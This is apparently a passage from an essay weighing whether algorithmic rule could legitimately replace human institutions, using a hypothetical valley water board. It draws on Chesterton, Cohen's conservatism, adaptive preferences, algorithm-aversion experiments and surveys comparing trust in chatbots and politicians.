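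The writer G. K. Chesterton made a similar point in *The Thing* (1929), using the example of a fence across a road. He argued that a reformer who can't see the use of the fence shouldn't remove it until he has found out what it is for. Once he knows, he may be allowed to destroy it.

The water board's monthly meeting could be such a fence. Farmers use it to report leaks, notice who is taking too much, and settle quarrels before they reach a court, though it looks like just a slow way to divide up water. Nobody writes most of this down, so engineers who replace the meeting with software might never know what they had removed, much as Bali's planners did not know what the water temples were for.

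The more readily people get rid of bad institutions, the more an institution's age counts in its favour. Suppose half of all new institutions are good, and nine in ten of the good ones last a century. If only three in ten bad ones last that long, 75 per cent of century-old institutions are good. If eight in ten do, the figure is 53 per cent, and age is very weak evidence of quality. Aristocracies lasted for centuries partly because they had soldiers to defend them. Survival is better evidence for a water board that voters could have abolished at any election, though they may never have considered doing so.

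According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, Burke thought a state needed some means of change to survive, and he favoured gradual reform based on experience. He also thought that government required more experience than anyone could gain in a lifetime. An AI system that has read centuries of records in a sense meets that requirement, though the records may leave out what happened in meetings.

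Chesterton's rule requires reformers to find out what an institution is for before they remove it, and they can do that research. Once the authority knows what the meeting does, it can hand the calculations to software and keep the meeting. The rule would also protect old software from hasty removal, though finding out what the software was for might be harder if nobody could follow how it worked.

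### Keeping something for its own sake

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. He thinks people can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of their own relation to it, so his argument doesn't depend on the old thing having a hidden use. He also thinks people should accept some things as given rather than try to improve everything.

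The bias has limits. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses it as a rule that *y* should replace *x* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

where *x* and *y* are the two things' intrinsic values and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets for already existing. If the water board is worth 100 and the extra weight is 10, Cohen would keep it when the alternative is worth 108 but replace it when the alternative is worth 112.

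This idea may not cover public institutions. People value a tax office almost entirely for what it does, so they lose little if something else does it better. A jury or a parliament is a better candidate, since many citizens think of it as part of their country's history and way of life. All Souls, Cohen's own Oxford college, is a standard example in this debate, which suggests that the idea can cover institutions as well as paintings. But Bushnell (2022) argues that people value institutions differently, so a bias towards existing ones can't be a universal basis for politics. For example, a farmer whose family has sat on the water board for generations may cherish it, while a farmer whose complaints it always ignored does not.

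Cohen also declined to say how much weight his principle should have when it conflicts with others. Harry (2007) quotes the passage in *The Truth in Conservatism* and partly disagrees with it. But Cohen did not want to conserve injustice, so he would hardly have kept the ambulance committee's rule if that meant 100 more deaths a year. His view is most plausible where the loss is small and falls on the people who care about the institution. If the valley's residents would rather keep their board and pay slightly more for water, nobody else has much reason to object.

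Bader raises a problem for Cohen's rule. Suppose the valley can choose between software worth 108 and software worth 112. Under the rule, it should replace the board only with the better software. But if it installs the worse one by mistake, that software now exists and gets its own extra weight of 10. The better software is only 4 points ahead, so the valley should now keep the worse one. The rule would therefore protect algorithmic institutions as soon as they took over, just as it protects human ones today.

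Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, instead bases the bias on people's attachments. Losing something one is attached to is painful, and someone who always wants to trade up, even to a slightly better spouse, will probably be less happy than someone who can be content. On this account, the bias fades gradually after the thing is gone. Nostalgia for a recently abolished water board therefore has some weight, but much less once the people who remember it have died. A fairly easy remedy may be to change institutions slowly enough for people to form new attachments.

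### Contentment under algorithmic rule

If people favour human rule today because it is familiar, they could later favour algorithmic rule for the same reason. Suppose that twenty years after the software takes over, 80 per cent of the valley's farmers say they are content. They may have found that it works well, or they may have adjusted their wishes to what is available, which philosophers call forming an adaptive preference.

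Jon Elster made the idea of adaptive preferences well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished adapting in this way from deliberately learning to want less and from learning by experience. Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the country has learned from experience. If her preference changes each time her options change, she is more likely to be adapting.

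Amartya Sen used a survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, to show how far such adaptation can go. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of the widows, who were generally worse off. Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who did not complain until a government programme taught them about nutrition and their rights. In both cases, reported satisfaction was a bad measure of how people were doing.

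Dismissing everyone who likes algorithmic rule in this way would be unfair, because people often come to like things that are good for them. The valley could look for signs that farmers really endorse the software, but they would need to know how comparable valleys did under elected boards, be able to criticise the software without losing water, and have a working alternative. If 80 per cent say they are content, but most of them would vote for a board once they learned that one could take over next month, they were probably resigned. If they still chose the software, and people who moved there from valleys with boards agreed with them, their contentment would be much harder to dismiss.

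These tests apply to human rule too. People have never had the option of living under a capable algorithmic government, so their contentment with parliaments may also be adaptive. Enthusiasm for machines has its own biases, such as some people's assumption that newer things are better. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that large technology companies have often described democracy as "outdated technology". Calling democracy outdated or traditional is not an argument for replacing or keeping it. Their handbook also includes proposals to repair and upgrade democracy, an option that is easy to overlook when the choice is between keeping and replacing it.

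People can also trust a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed about two-fifths of the events it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed hardly any.

One way to check for both kinds of bias is to imagine the history reversed. Suppose software had run the valley for a century and someone proposed replacing it with an elected board. Would the software's critics still want the board, and would its supporters ask for as little evidence before switching to the board as they now ask for before switching to software? People do sometimes choose new human institutions, and familiarity can't explain much of their appeal. In 2016, Ireland set up a citizens' assembly with 99 members chosen at random, and its recommendations led to a referendum on abortion.

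### Do people dislike algorithms?

Experiments have found both distrust of algorithms and a preference for them. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast things such as how well business students would do, and then choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. People who had watched the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. In later experiments, people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

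In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite pattern, which they called algorithm appreciation. People changed their estimates more when they thought the advice came from an algorithm than from other people. The effect was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and experts relied on algorithmic advice less than ordinary people.

These results are compatible, because Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail. The results are evidence against the idea that people simply dislike unfamiliar machines, since people often trusted an algorithm until they saw it make mistakes. But making a forecast is very different from being governed, so the results may not apply to algorithmic governance.

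In a 2020 experiment with 572 people, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich compared decisions by European Union politicians, by AI alone, and by the two together. Participants thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They rated the process and results of the joint arrangement about as highly as those of politicians alone, but tended to see AI alone as illegitimate.

Other researchers have measured how much each feature of a system matters to people by using conjoint experiments, in which participants choose between systems that differ in several ways at once. Pascal König and colleagues found in 2022 that people cared more about how effective a public algorithm was than about its transparency or whether those affected had helped to design it. Such experiments show what people will give up for better results, but only among the options the researchers offer.

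### Trust in chatbots and politicians

Some recent surveys seem to show that people would welcome rule by AI, but two reports describe one of the results differently. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Because people answered separately about chatbots and officials, the share who trusted their chatbot but not officials could be anywhere from 30 to 58 per cent.

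The comparison is also uneven, because a chatbot mostly helps its user with things she has asked for, while a politician has to tax her and balance her interests against other people's. Someone may trust her accountant more than her mayor without wanting the accountant to be mayor. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that people in the same surveys trusted AI companies less than the chatbots those companies make, and a government that relied on a chatbot would also rely on its maker.

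Figures are lower when surveys ask about decisions. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in a 2025 round with 1,052 participants in 68 countries, nearly 38 per cent thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. Wording matters here too. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) describes a 2019 IE University survey in which a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. The university's 2021 survey found about twice as much support for replacing at least some politicians. Opinion may have shifted, but replacing some politicians is also a much smaller step.

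The ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, comes closest to the question of deference:

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| AI could make better decisions for me than elected representatives | 36.6% |
| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately | 65.8% |
| AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decides more accurately | 70.6% |
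| For community decisions, I would most like AI to help me understand the issues while I decide | 49.7% |
| For community decisions, I would most like a human to decide on my behalf | 8.4% |
| For community decisions, I would most like AI to decide on my behalf | 3.7% |

At most about a tenth of the people who thought AI would decide better than politicians wanted it to decide. Most people seem to separate being right from being in charge, much as Estlund does. Few wanted a human to decide for them either, although that is how most public decisions are made now. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people are simply attached to what they know. Many seem to want more say than they have today, with AI helping them use it.

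One reason for caution is that the participants were internet users recruited through a research website, and 67 per cent were under 35. Saying that one wants to decide is also easier than attending meetings. Some people may have refused partly because they doubted the premise that AI would be more accurate. Still, *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports a similar pattern in Britain and Japan, where people were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to it.

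Trust in AI can look high partly because trust in government is low. Most Americans have little or no trust in what the federal government tells them about several major issues, and that trust has fallen since 2024, according to Fortune's *Six in 10 Americans don't trust what the federal government tells them* (2026). But people who give up on politicians don't necessarily embrace AI. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reported in August that AI had not won the public's trust and that the companies behind it had even less. In October, YouGov's *How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026) asked Americans about a chatbot run by the federal government. People who dislike chatbots and people who dislike the government could give the same answer to that question for different reasons.

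None of these surveys can establish that algorithmic rule would be legitimate. If only results matter, people's opinions count mainly through their effects, such as whether farmers obey the water rules. If procedure matters too, acceptance is relevant, but a survey answer isn't consent, and a majority can't consent for everyone else. Suppose 90 per cent of the valley likes the software and the other 10 per cent are grain farmers whose water it has cut. The software's popularity gives those farmers no reason to think the cut is fair.

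Surveys are more useful for finding out what people object to. If grain farmers dislike the software because they can't appeal, the authority can let them. If they object to any software setting the shares, however accurate, better forecasts won't satisfy them. A binding vote every few years on whether to keep the software would be better evidence than a survey because the voters would have to live with the result, but only if an elected board was ready to take over.
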